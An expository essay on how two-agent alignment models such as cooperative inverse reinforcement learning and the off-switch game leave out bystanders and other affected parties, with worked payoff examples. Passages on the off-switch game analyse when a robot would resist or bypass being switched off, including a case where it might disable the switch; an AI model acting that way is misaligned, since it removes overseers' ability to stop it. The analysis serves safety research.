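# Abstraction traps in two-agent models of AI alignment

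## The two-agent model and the two traps

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the objectives people actually have, rather than on a faulty statement of them. Much of its formal work uses a two-agent model, a mathematical description with one human, one machine and no other party with interests. Such models are small enough to prove things about, but the settings in which people use AI usually involve more parties. One company builds the system and another deploys it, several people may give it instructions, and others are affected by the results.

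Scholars who draw on science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies and societies shape each other, use the term "abstraction traps" for the errors that result when engineers leave out too much of these surroundings. Two of these traps bear directly on alignment models. A modeler falls into the framing trap by drawing the model's boundary, the line between what it represents and what it leaves out, too narrowly for the goal in question. People fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution built for one social setting in another where its assumptions fail.

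### The assistance game

The assistance game is a widely used two-agent model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name in its title, usually shortened to CIRL.

The problem behind the two-agent model dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop should first be certain they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. It earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely.

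One remedy is to have the machine work out the objective by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes a record of someone's behavior and infers the reward function, the numerical score that the behavior would maximize. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this as an answer to Wiener. First, a robot that adopts the inferred reward as its own will pursue the wrong goal. After watching a person's mornings, it would try to get coffee for itself, when it should only learn that the person wants coffee. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. The person would teach the robot better by explaining the steps and showing where the spare coffee is, and the robot would learn more by asking questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

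The assistance game allows for all of this by treating human and machine as two players on the same side. It has these parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the sets of actions open to the human and to the machine.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter θ is the number or set of numbers that fixes what the human wants. Only the human observes it.
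- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), one reward function, whose value both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior: a probability distribution over the first state and the reward parameter, known to both players.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from the prior. θ stays fixed throughout. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. A policy is a rule that picks a player's next action based on everything that player has seen so far. The optimal solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

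Both players receive the same reward, called the common payoff, which gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn without anyone writing teaching or learning into the objective. The common payoff also distinguishes the model from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee with his own desires. In the assistance game the machine has no desires of its own, so misalignment can come only from its ignorance of θ. Because θ is the only private information, the optimal pair of policies is also easier to compute than in most games of this type. However, the optimum assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow a policy.

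In their abstract, they write that a machine should align its values with those of "the humans in its environment", but their definition includes only one human. They also call this human the principal, meaning the person whose objective the machine is meant to serve. They knew of this gap and, in their review of related work, suggested an extension in which the machine maximizes the collective utility of a group of humans with possibly competing objectives, but they did not develop it.

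### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a robot that helps a person make paperclips and staples. The person's preference between the two is expressed by θ, a number between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. In the first of two rounds, the person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while the robot watches. In the second, the robot works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

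The reward is linear in θ, so the robot's decision depends only on m, the mean of its belief about θ. The three options compare as follows.

| The robot makes | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90m |
| 50 paperclips and 50 staples | 50m + 50(1 − m) = 50 |
| 90 staples | 90(1 − m) |

Making only paperclips beats the mixed batch when 90m > 50, or m > 5/9. Making only staples beats it when 90(1 − m) > 50, or m < 4/9. Between those values the robot should make 50 of each. At m = 1/2, for instance, either specialized batch is worth only 45.

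The robot's beliefs about θ depend on how it interprets the first round. Suppose that it starts out regarding every value of θ as equally likely, and that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3. The mean of that range is 1/6, so the robot makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75.

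The same example shows why acting efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behavior would infer from two staples only that θ is below 1/2. It would estimate θ at the mean, 1/4, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, the robot would make the mixed batch, worth 50. She would give up 0.02 in the first round and gain 4.1 in the second. In the game's equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). The lower limit is where the value of 92 staples over the two rounds, 92(1 − θ), equals the value of 51 of each item, which is 51. The upper limit follows in the same way for paperclips.

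Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot across a grid where some areas carry more reward than others, and the robot then navigates on its own from a random starting point. The researchers compared an "expert" demonstration, which heads for the best spot and stays there, with an instructive one, which also visits other areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the instructive demonstration left the robot with a better estimate of the reward and a smaller loss of reward. The "human" was an algorithm in both conditions, so the result supports the reasoning inside the model but is not evidence about how people teach.

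Researchers still build on this structure. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version that repeats over many rounds. The human's preference may change between rounds, and the assistant sees the human's actions but never the preference. The model still has one human and one assistant, who share one reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise has a human who knows the goal and a robot that must infer it. It also notes a concern from the alignment literature that a robot that reads actions as deliberate lessons may go wrong with a user who is not trying to teach. That concern is about an assumption the model makes about its one human, whereas the traps mostly concern what the model leaves out.

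### Abstraction and its frames

The account of the traps comes from fair machine learning, a neighboring field that tries to build predictive models that do not treat groups of people inequitably. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), who worked in the field themselves, criticized its general method. They define abstraction as describing a system as a black box, which means stating its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them while ignoring its internals and where the inputs come from. They regard abstraction as essential to computer science. But they argue that fairness and justice are properties of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that it is a category error to certify a piece of software as fair when it is only one part of such a system.

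They distinguish three frames by how much each includes within its boundary. The algorithmic frame covers a model and the relation between its inputs and outputs. Researchers using it usually ask how accurately the model predicts new cases of the same kind, and they cannot define fairness within it. In the data frame, researchers can also examine the inputs and outputs themselves, so they can check whether the training data are biased against a group and correct them. The sociotechnical frame adds the decisions of people and institutions, and it is the only one in which fairness can be assessed from end to end.

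The last of these frames is very broad, and de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide it into three. The operational frame covers the people who work directly with the system and the process they control. The organizational frame adds management, design work, maintenance and complaint procedures, and the institutional frame adds laws, standards and unwritten norms. They defend abstraction more firmly than Selbst and colleagues do. A data scientist and a caseworker in the same employment service could not coordinate without simplified pictures of each other's work. They call a simplification a misabstraction when it omits critical context and causes trouble once someone returns the result to the setting it was made for.

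The assistance game has a wider frame than most of the work Selbst and colleagues criticize, because it includes a person with her own actions and knowledge. In de Troya and colleagues' terms, it reaches the operational frame but goes no further. The office-supplies example includes the person and the robot, but leaves out the firm that sold the robot, the employer who pays for the wire, and any rule about what either may do.

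### The framing trap and the judge

Selbst and colleagues define the framing trap as a failure to model the entire system "over which a social criterion, such as fairness ...". How much a model must include therefore depends on the criterion. A narrow model is a mistake only when someone states a goal that depends on something the model leaves out.

The main example is pretrial risk assessment in the United States. After an arrest, a court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep the person in jail until trial. Many courts use a statistical score for the risk that the defendant will fail to appear at hearings. A developer might guarantee that if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below a stated percentage. But in most places the score goes to a judge as a recommendation. Some judges defer to it, some ignore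 it, and some depart from it in a biased way. Justice depends on whether the defendant goes home, which the judge decides.

The guarantee can fail once a judge acts on the score. Suppose the score recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. A judge follows 90% of the release recommendations for the first group and 60% for the second, and detains everyone else. She therefore releases 54 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 36 of every 100 in the second. Examining the score would not reveal this gap, because the score recommends release at the same rate for both groups.

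Later evidence supports the premise that judges vary. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Half of this variation could not be explained by anything the researchers observed about the judges. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that Kentucky's release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, after the assessment became mandatory, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

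RAND also found that racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the score more often. Judges with high rates of following it released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, and those defendants reoffended no more. Following the score may well have been better than departing from it. We can learn this only by studying the score and the judges together, as Selbst and colleagues recommend.

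As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues borrow the idea of "heterogeneous engineering" from the sociologist John Law, which means that designers should think about machines and the people around them at the same time. Designers cannot include everything in a model, and trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, which they expect to give better results while keeping the problem somewhat tractable. Their list of social elements includes possibilities for human action, so the assistance game meets this minimum. However, a model can meet the minimum and still leave out the social element on which a given claim depends.

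### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues define the portability trap as a failure to understand how "repurposing algorithmic solutions designed for one social context" can mislead, produce inaccurate results or do other harm in a different one. They trace it to professional habits. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and machine learning practitioners group problems by type of task. Predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work are all classification problems, so a better classifier seems like an advance in all three. Some researchers in fair machine learning went further and designed a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier.

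Each such method assumes, for example, that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, or that the groups in question are, on the whole, alike with respect to the task. Either assumption may hold in one setting and fail in another, even a similar one. Two courts in different jurisdictions can differ enough in their local concerns about fairness that a model designed for one does not suit the other. Statistical methods for moving a model between settings help only to a degree, because they represent a change of setting as a change in the distribution of the data. They would not capture a difference in the courts' rules about who may contest a score.

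Technologies outside computing can also fail in a new setting. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people there metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed. Akrich uses the word "script" for the way designers expect a technology to be used. A script works only when the other people and devices in it are in place.

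Avoiding one trap makes the other harder to avoid. Selbst and colleagues point out that if a designer avoids the framing trap by building a particular court's judges and procedures into the model, the model does not carry over to another court. Each detail added to fit one setting is another assumption to check in the next.

Selbst and colleagues name three other traps. The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of concepts such as fairness, which can be procedural, dependent on context and open to dispute. The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a new technology changes the behavior and values of the social system it enters. The solutionism trap is the failure to recognize that the best solution may involve no technology. They recommend considering all five traps in reverse order, so that designers ask whether to build anything before they ask where to draw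 the boundary.

### From fairness to AI safety

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) extended the traps to AI safety. They compared AI safety with fair machine learning and with work on robots and other automated systems that operate among people. They say each field formed around one danger: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for automation.

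They restate the traps in terms of a "bounding box" that researchers draw around what they study. Drawing the box always risks the framing trap, and assuming an old box fits a new context is the portability trap. They also link the two causally, saying that the framing trap often appears as the portability trap. If a researcher leaves the financial system out of a model of lending and the criminal justice system out of a model of detention, the two models look the same, and the researcher may treat the two decisions alike.

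Andrus and colleagues credit AI safety with asking whether a machine's stated objective is the intended one, which other engineers took as given. In that sense, they see the field as an attempt to escape the framing trap. They count the assistance game among the results, and describe it as a largely technical approach that borrows its core principles from economic game theory. But they argue that such attempts sometimes still frame the problem too narrowly. Their evidence is historical and conceptual. The paper is about training graduate students, and it does not test an assistance game with more than two parties.

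Andrus and colleagues make their most pointed remark about the model in a parenthesis. Citing the 2016 paper, they write that certain formalisms in AI safety can be understood as a game between a principal and an agent, and that these then serve as both mechanism design and a kind of interface between user and robot. In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, a designer first specifies an outcome and then arranges the participants' incentives so that they bring it about. An interface is narrower, since it lets one person tell one device what she wants. They present the double role as a sign of confused metaphors, which students should learn to recognize, but do not develop the point.

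Who the model must include depends on whether it is read as an interface or as mechanism design. As an interface, the office-supplies game needs only the user and the robot, because the question is whether the robot makes what its user prefers. In mechanism design, the question is whether the arrangement leads to a desired outcome, given everyone whose choices affect it. If a colleague draws on the same stock, or the employer limits the supply of wire, the game must include their incentives too. The same equations can therefore be adequate under the first reading and too narrow under the second, and a proof about them will not show which reading a reader has in mind.

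Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) extend the comparison with mechanism design in a companion paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. They argue that AI safety leaves the dynamics of a domain largely unmodeled and trusts optimization to handle them, as long as the desired end result comes about. Automation researchers, by contrast, start with the physical laws and human habits that govern a road, then look for controls that keep cars from crashing. Their account of AI safety is only half right for the assistance game, whose definition includes transition probabilities T that can represent any dynamics the modeler specifies. But the definition doesn't require the modeler to specify much. In the office-supplies example, T only adds the new paperclips and staples to the pile and advances the round.

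Researchers have also raised the worry about portability in work on current AI systems. The survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identifies a group of 32 papers that treat alignment as a matter of safety constraints, such as which requests a model should refuse. Researchers in this group often adopt standards from existing datasets without systematically checking whether criteria developed for one population suit another.

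## Checking whether the boundary fits the claim

Andrus and colleagues advise researchers to ask, as the last of five questions about a project, whether the framing includes all relevant actors. But a person who is irrelevant to one claim about a robot may be central to another, so a check has to start from the claim:

1. Write down the guarantee: which outcome, for whom, compared with what alternative, and under which assumptions.
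2. List everyone the deployed system touches, including people who never use it.
3. Add these people to the model, at least on paper, and ask whether the guarantee still holds.

The model of the office-supplies robot guarantees that the optimal pair of policies gives the user the highest expected reward, provided that she and the robot can settle on those policies in advance. People outside the model might include her employer, the firm that sold the robot, and a colleague in the same room. If the colleague takes staples from the pile, the guarantee fails because the user no longer gets the reward that the model predicts. A judge who departs from a risk score can undo a fairness guarantee in the same way. If the colleague only suffers from the noise, the guarantee still holds, but it does not support a claim that the robot is good for the office.

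### Four places for a person

A modeler can include someone and still give her interests no weight. The list is therefore more useful if it records which of four places each person has in the model:

- A source of information about the objective is someone from whose words or behavior the machine learns what to pursue.
- A decision-maker chooses her own actions, and her choices can respond to what is at stake.
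- A bearer of payoff is someone whose gains and losses enter the reward.
- A person is part of the dynamics when the modeler represents her behavior only as a pattern to predict, like the weather.

Predictive policing shows how these places can differ in a real deployment. Police departments use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will occur and decide where to patrol. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats it as a case of misalignment. The stated purpose is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software relies on past arrests. Arrests are a better record of where police have been active than of where crime has occurred.

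| Place | Assistance game | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information about the objective | The human, whose actions are evidence about θ | The developers, who choose what to predict, and the police, whose arrest records stand in for crime |
| Decision-maker | The human and the machine | The police, who decide where to patrol and whom to arrest |
| Bearer of payoff | The human, whose reward the machine shares | No person directly; the objective rewards accurate forecasts, which the police use |
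| Part of the dynamics only | Anyone else, at most through the transition probabilities T | Residents, whose future arrests the software forecasts |

In the assistance game, the same human informs the machine, makes decisions and receives the payoff, so it is easy to overlook that these are separate roles. In predictive policing, different people fill these roles, and the residents only receive the payoff. The software predicts what will happen to them, but their interests do not count.

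Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send 60 of their 100 patrols to the first. If arrests are proportional to patrols, 60 percent of arrests will come from that district, and police who follow a forecast based on those arrests will send 60 patrols there again. The software's forecast of arrests will be accurate every year, so it would meet a guarantee of accuracy even though it does not treat the two districts alike.

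Safety rules can give some protection to people whom a model treats only as part of the dynamics. Andrus and colleagues describe research on automated vehicles in which engineers treat people as disturbances or as behavior to predict. A car changing lanes might follow an aggressive plan based on how other drivers are likely to react, with a safety rule that takes over if someone behaves unexpectedly. The rule helps prevent a crash, but if the plan relies on another driver braking, the plan doesn't have to account for the time that driver loses.

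Whether a model treats a person as an agent or as part of the environment also determines what she can do in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the assistance game with earlier work by Fern and colleagues on digital assistants, which treated the human as part of the environment. They think the human must be a decision-maker because otherwise she would have no incentive to teach.

### The off-switch game

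The same distinction decides the result in a well-known safety model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. The question matters because a machine cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

In the game, the robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to the human. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it does not know U and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. It has three options:

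- It can act at once, bypassing the human, who then receives U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human either allows it and receives U, or switches the robot off and receives 0.
- It can switch itself off, so that the human receives 0.

Without consulting the human, the best the robot can achieve is the larger of E[U], the average value of the action, and 0. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the difference:

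Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0. This is because the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good for her, and free information cannot lower a decision-maker's expected utility.

Suppose the action's value U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human allows the action only when U is positive. If the modeler instead treats her as part of the dynamics, and she allows the action half the time regardless of U, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better to act without asking. If she allows the action with any fixed probability p, waiting is worth p·E[U], which never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot gains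 from deferring to her only if her decision depends on U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes. They give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The positive term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's permission depends closely on what the action is worth. The negative term is large when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad and the human often overrides that guess. A confident robot therefore has a reason not to wait for permission if the human's decisions are erratic.

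This analysis tests the model's assumption about how well the human decides, but it doesn't change the boundary. *The Off-Switch Game* lists "adding a second human" among the complications for future work. It also suggests that, at the extreme, the two players could represent the whole human race and all AI systems. That reading includes every human in the model, but it requires humanity to have a single utility function and make a single decision about the switch.

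### Adding a bystander

Now suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the human with equal chance, and always costs a bystander 15. The human knows what the action is worth to her and considers only that. The average payoffs are:

| The robot | Human | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Proposes the action and waits | 5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

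Waiting is still the best option for the human, so the theorem holds. But it is worse for the two people together than doing nothing, because when the human allows the action, she gains 10 and the bystander loses 15. The robot can learn from her decision whether the action is good for her, but not whether it is good overall. In the original game, the robot never has a reason to switch itself off rather than ask a rational human. Here it would have one if its goal were to maximize the two people's total payoff.

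The result also depends on how much the action harms the bystander. If the harm is c, waiting yields a total of 5 − c/2, which is positive when c is below 10. In that range, the human allows the action only when it benefits the human and the bystander overall. Adding a bystander is therefore not enough to defeat the broader claim. Acting at once yields −c, so waiting is always better by 5 + c/2.

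The comparison can reverse if the bystander benefits. Suppose the action always gives the bystander 15. Acting at once then yields 15 in total, while waiting yields 12.5 because the human blocks the action half the time for her own reasons.

If the human cared about the bystander as much as about herself, the bystander's loss would be part of U. The action in the first example would then be worth −5 or −25 to her, and she would switch the robot off in both cases. The off-switch theorem protects other people to the extent that the person at the switch cares about them.

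Adding a person can also weaken the result for the human at the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that, in the model, she is the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide whether to act. A second person could be that source even if the action did not affect him.

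Later versions of the game have changed other features. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who cannot rank some outcomes, perhaps because she has several utility functions in mind, but it still has one human and one robot. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second robot. Each robot can act or ask the human for supervision, and the human follows a fixed strategy. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases a robot becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. The opposite happens with one robot, which suggests that modelers should rework the result whenever they add a party.

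### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix provides an alternative checklist. He starts from the principal–agent problem and says that an alignment problem can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from hers or one of them has information the other lacks. He then describes three axes along which a system can be misaligned:

- Objectives: how well does the formal objective capture the true goal?
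- Information: how well can people observe, understand and verify what the system does?
- Principals: whose interests count?

Improvement on one axis does not guarantee improvement on another. A system could perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent while serving one group at the expense of others. The axes also interact. In predictive policing, for example, arrests are a poor proxy for crime, and the communities that bear the consequences are the least able to get the system corrected.

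This checklist covers errors that the four places don't. A modeler could put every person in the right place and still choose a bad proxy or build a system that nobody can inspect. The checklist also suits a deployed system better than a proof would, because LaCroix thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. He would have us ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what we give up to make it so.

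The four places are more precise than LaCroix's axes for checking a formal guarantee. LaCroix uses "principals" both for the people who build, deploy, profit from or use a system, whom he calls shareholders, and for the people it affects, whom he calls stakeholders. A resident of a heavily policed district is therefore a principal, even though the software doesn't serve her. It is reasonable to say that her interests ought to count, but calling her a principal obscures whether they do. In the bystander example, the robot pursues exactly the human's utility and learns all it needs to know about that utility from her decision. We could detect a problem only on the principals axis, and that axis would not show that the broader claim fails once the cost passes 10.

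LaCroix also predicts when a narrow boundary will cause trouble. His "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, enter more settings and affect more varied groups. He offers it as a claim about structure, not a theorem. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a tightly specified target and few direct stakeholders. For a system like AlphaFold, the list in the second step of the check is short, and a small model may cover it.

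### How often researchers look past the pair

Two reviews published in 2026 give some indirect evidence of how widely alignment researchers draw the boundary, though neither counts how many papers model a bystander.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, by Dönmez and Falenska, covers 281 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and kept the 1,089 that matched at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". Removing groups of papers on other topics, such as medical text and code generation, left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and found that 497 were about alignment. The final 281 were those that dealt with both text and the social side of alignment.

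The largest group, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimizing for people's preferences. Another 25 fit a system to particular users. Some papers look at wider populations, with 45 studying bias, often by comparing a model's outputs across groups, and 16 studying differences between cultures. But Dönmez and Falenska find that papers often do not make clear which population is relevant or why. They recommend that researchers consider "impacted non-users" and communities as well as users.

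Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers closely. They chose four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback or preferences, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citation count and dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. They judged that 91 percent of the remaining papers did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow.

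They also report that most papers take an individual rather than a collective approach to values. This is weak evidence of a focus on the pair, because their annotators agreed on this question only 61 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.028 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). On whether a paper states whose values it uses, the annotators agreed 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The finding about unnamed groups is therefore more reliable, although agreement on it is still modest.

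Both reviews draw mainly on research about language models, so they do not measure how often designers of assistance games include more people. They do show that many authors leave "for whom" out of their claims, and without it a reader cannot complete even the first step of the check.

### The case for narrow models

Some researchers choose a narrow boundary deliberately. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. A system that buys apples because it mistakenly believes she wants them is still aligned in this sense. He accepts that broader definitions are defensible, but prefers the narrow one because the others bring in many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and probably need entirely different techniques. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called this narrower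 property "intent alignment".

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano explains that his 10 percent risk estimate covers only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI turns out not even to be trying to do that. He says the estimate leaves out most of the things people normally worry about. It therefore doesn't show that he thinks AI risk as a whole is low.

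The argument for working on the narrow problem is strong. If nobody can build a machine that reliably tries to help one person, a fair procedure for combining many people's wishes will be of little use, because the machine would not follow the result. Critch and Krueger (2020) make a similar point in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They distinguish four cases of delegation, from one or several humans to one or several AI systems. They call alignment in the simplest case, with one human and one system, "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, and they expect research on it to improve our understanding of the other three.

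The paper's "single human" can be an institution if its members are aligned and organized well enough for the AI system to treat it as one human, though the paper leaves open when this holds. A company with a settled policy might therefore fit a two-agent model. A bystander would not change the count, because the four cases record only who delegates.

Critch and Krueger nonetheless warn against limiting research to one human and one system. Others will want to share control of a powerful system, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and they will have reasons to sell copies. If a breakthrough in serving one person leads companies to release several systems for different customers, the most complicated case will arise before anyone has studied how the systems interact. Research on one human and one system is still useful, but applying it too early could do harm.

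Critch and Krueger are less certain that the wider problem needs a technical solution in advance. People might coordinate through ordinary institutions, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Critch and Krueger do not predict which pattern AI will follow, and they recommend preparing for the harder one.

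In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defend formal work on different grounds. They accept much of the criticism of technical solutions to social problems but argue that a formal model can be valuable without being a solution. One of its uses is diagnosis, though they caution that diagnosing a problem does not solve it. The off-switch game works well as a diagnosis because it traces a robot's resistance to being switched off to its certainty about the objective.

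Building a formal model also requires people to state their choices. In research on subsidies for households at risk of financial trouble, Abebe and colleagues describe two reasonable goals, minimizing the expected number of households that get into trouble and minimizing the risk for the worst-off household. These goals can rank households in exactly opposite orders. Similar goals conflict in the bystander example. If the action lowers the bystander's payoff by 4, waiting gives the higher total payoff, which is 3. Switching off is better for protecting whoever does worst, because waiting lowers the bystander's payoff by 2 on average.

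Formal work can also rebut claims about what technology can do. For instance, when two groups have different rates of the behavior that a risk score predicts, any well-calibrated score will produce different error rates for them. Small models are particularly useful for rebutting claims because a method that fails with one cooperative human does not work for everyone, even though success with one human would not establish that it works with two.

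People may start to aim for a measurement that was meant for diagnosis. US employment regulators treat selecting people from one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for another as evidence of discrimination. Abebe and colleagues report that some practitioners now enforce this ratio strictly while neglecting other forms of bias. A designer could make the same mistake with Δ by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. *The Off-Switch Game* finds that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but, past a certain point, makes the robot less useful to the human.

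### When a narrow boundary is an error

A model's boundary is too narrow if the claim covers people whose interests the model leaves out, or if someone outside the model can change what happens to the people inside it. Otherwise the model supports a narrow claim, though readers may still mistake it for a broader one.

*The Off-Switch Game* concludes that machines are safer when their designers leave them suitably unsure of what they should pursue. For the person at the switch, this follows from the analysis, provided that her decisions are good enough. Whether it holds for everyone depends on how the action affects other people. In the example where the bystander loses 15, a robot that waits is better for the pair than one that acts at once, but worse than one that stays off. In the example where he gains 15, waiting is worse for the pair than acting.

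Authors can prevent this confusion by saying whom a result covers. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which says its method aligns the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than with any broader notion of human values. The boundary fits the claim, though critics may still object to that choice of people.

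## Adding people who are affected but not served

A third party is someone the machine affects but was not built to serve. The simplest way to add one to a two-agent model is to write down what she gains or loses and leave the rest unchanged.

### A neighbor in the office

Suppose the user of the robot that makes paperclips and staples has θ = 0.3, so a paperclip is worth 0.3 to her and a staple 0.7. A neighbor at the next desk loses 0.4 for every staple, perhaps because cutting them is noisy, and loses nothing for a paperclip.

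| The robot makes | User | Neighbor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 50 paperclips and 50 staples | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| 90 staples | 63 | −36 | 27 |

The two-agent model contains only the user's column, so 90 staples comes out best. The mixed batch is better for the two people together, because it leaves the user 13 worse off and the neighbor 16 better off.

Better learning does not help, because θ does not include the neighbor's 0.4. A robot that knew θ exactly would still make 90 staples. The user also taught the robot correctly about her own preferences, since making two staples in the first round is the right choice for θ = 0.3.

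The modeler therefore has to find out the neighbor's loss per staple separately, and fairly precisely. If the neighbor loses less than 0.325 per staple, 90 staples give the highest total. If he loses more than 0.46, 90 paperclips do. Asking him is risky because he could exaggerate, and a robot that believed a claimed loss of 0.5 would give him complete quiet. The total also treats one unit of the user's reward as equal to one unit of the neighbor's, a judgment by the modeler that watching the user will not confirm.

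### Can θ include concern for others?

A defender of the two-agent model can reply that θ stands for everything the user wants, which may include peace for her neighbor. Suppose she gives his cost a weight w, where 0 means that she ignores it and 1 means that she minds it as much as a cost of her own. To her, 90 staples are worth 63 − 36w and the mixed batch is worth 50 − 20w. She prefers the mixed batch only when w exceeds 13/16, or about 0.81, so she would still want the staples if she minded his cost 80 percent as much as her own.

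The reply works better when the harm is severe. Her choice changes once the weight she gives his interests, multiplied by the harm each staple does him, exceeds 0.325. If that harm were 4, a weight of one twelfth would be enough. A two-agent model can therefore rely on the user's ordinary decency to rule out grave harms to others, provided the user knows about them. It gives much less protection against moderate harms and, as with the bystander in the off-switch game, none if the user is indifferent.

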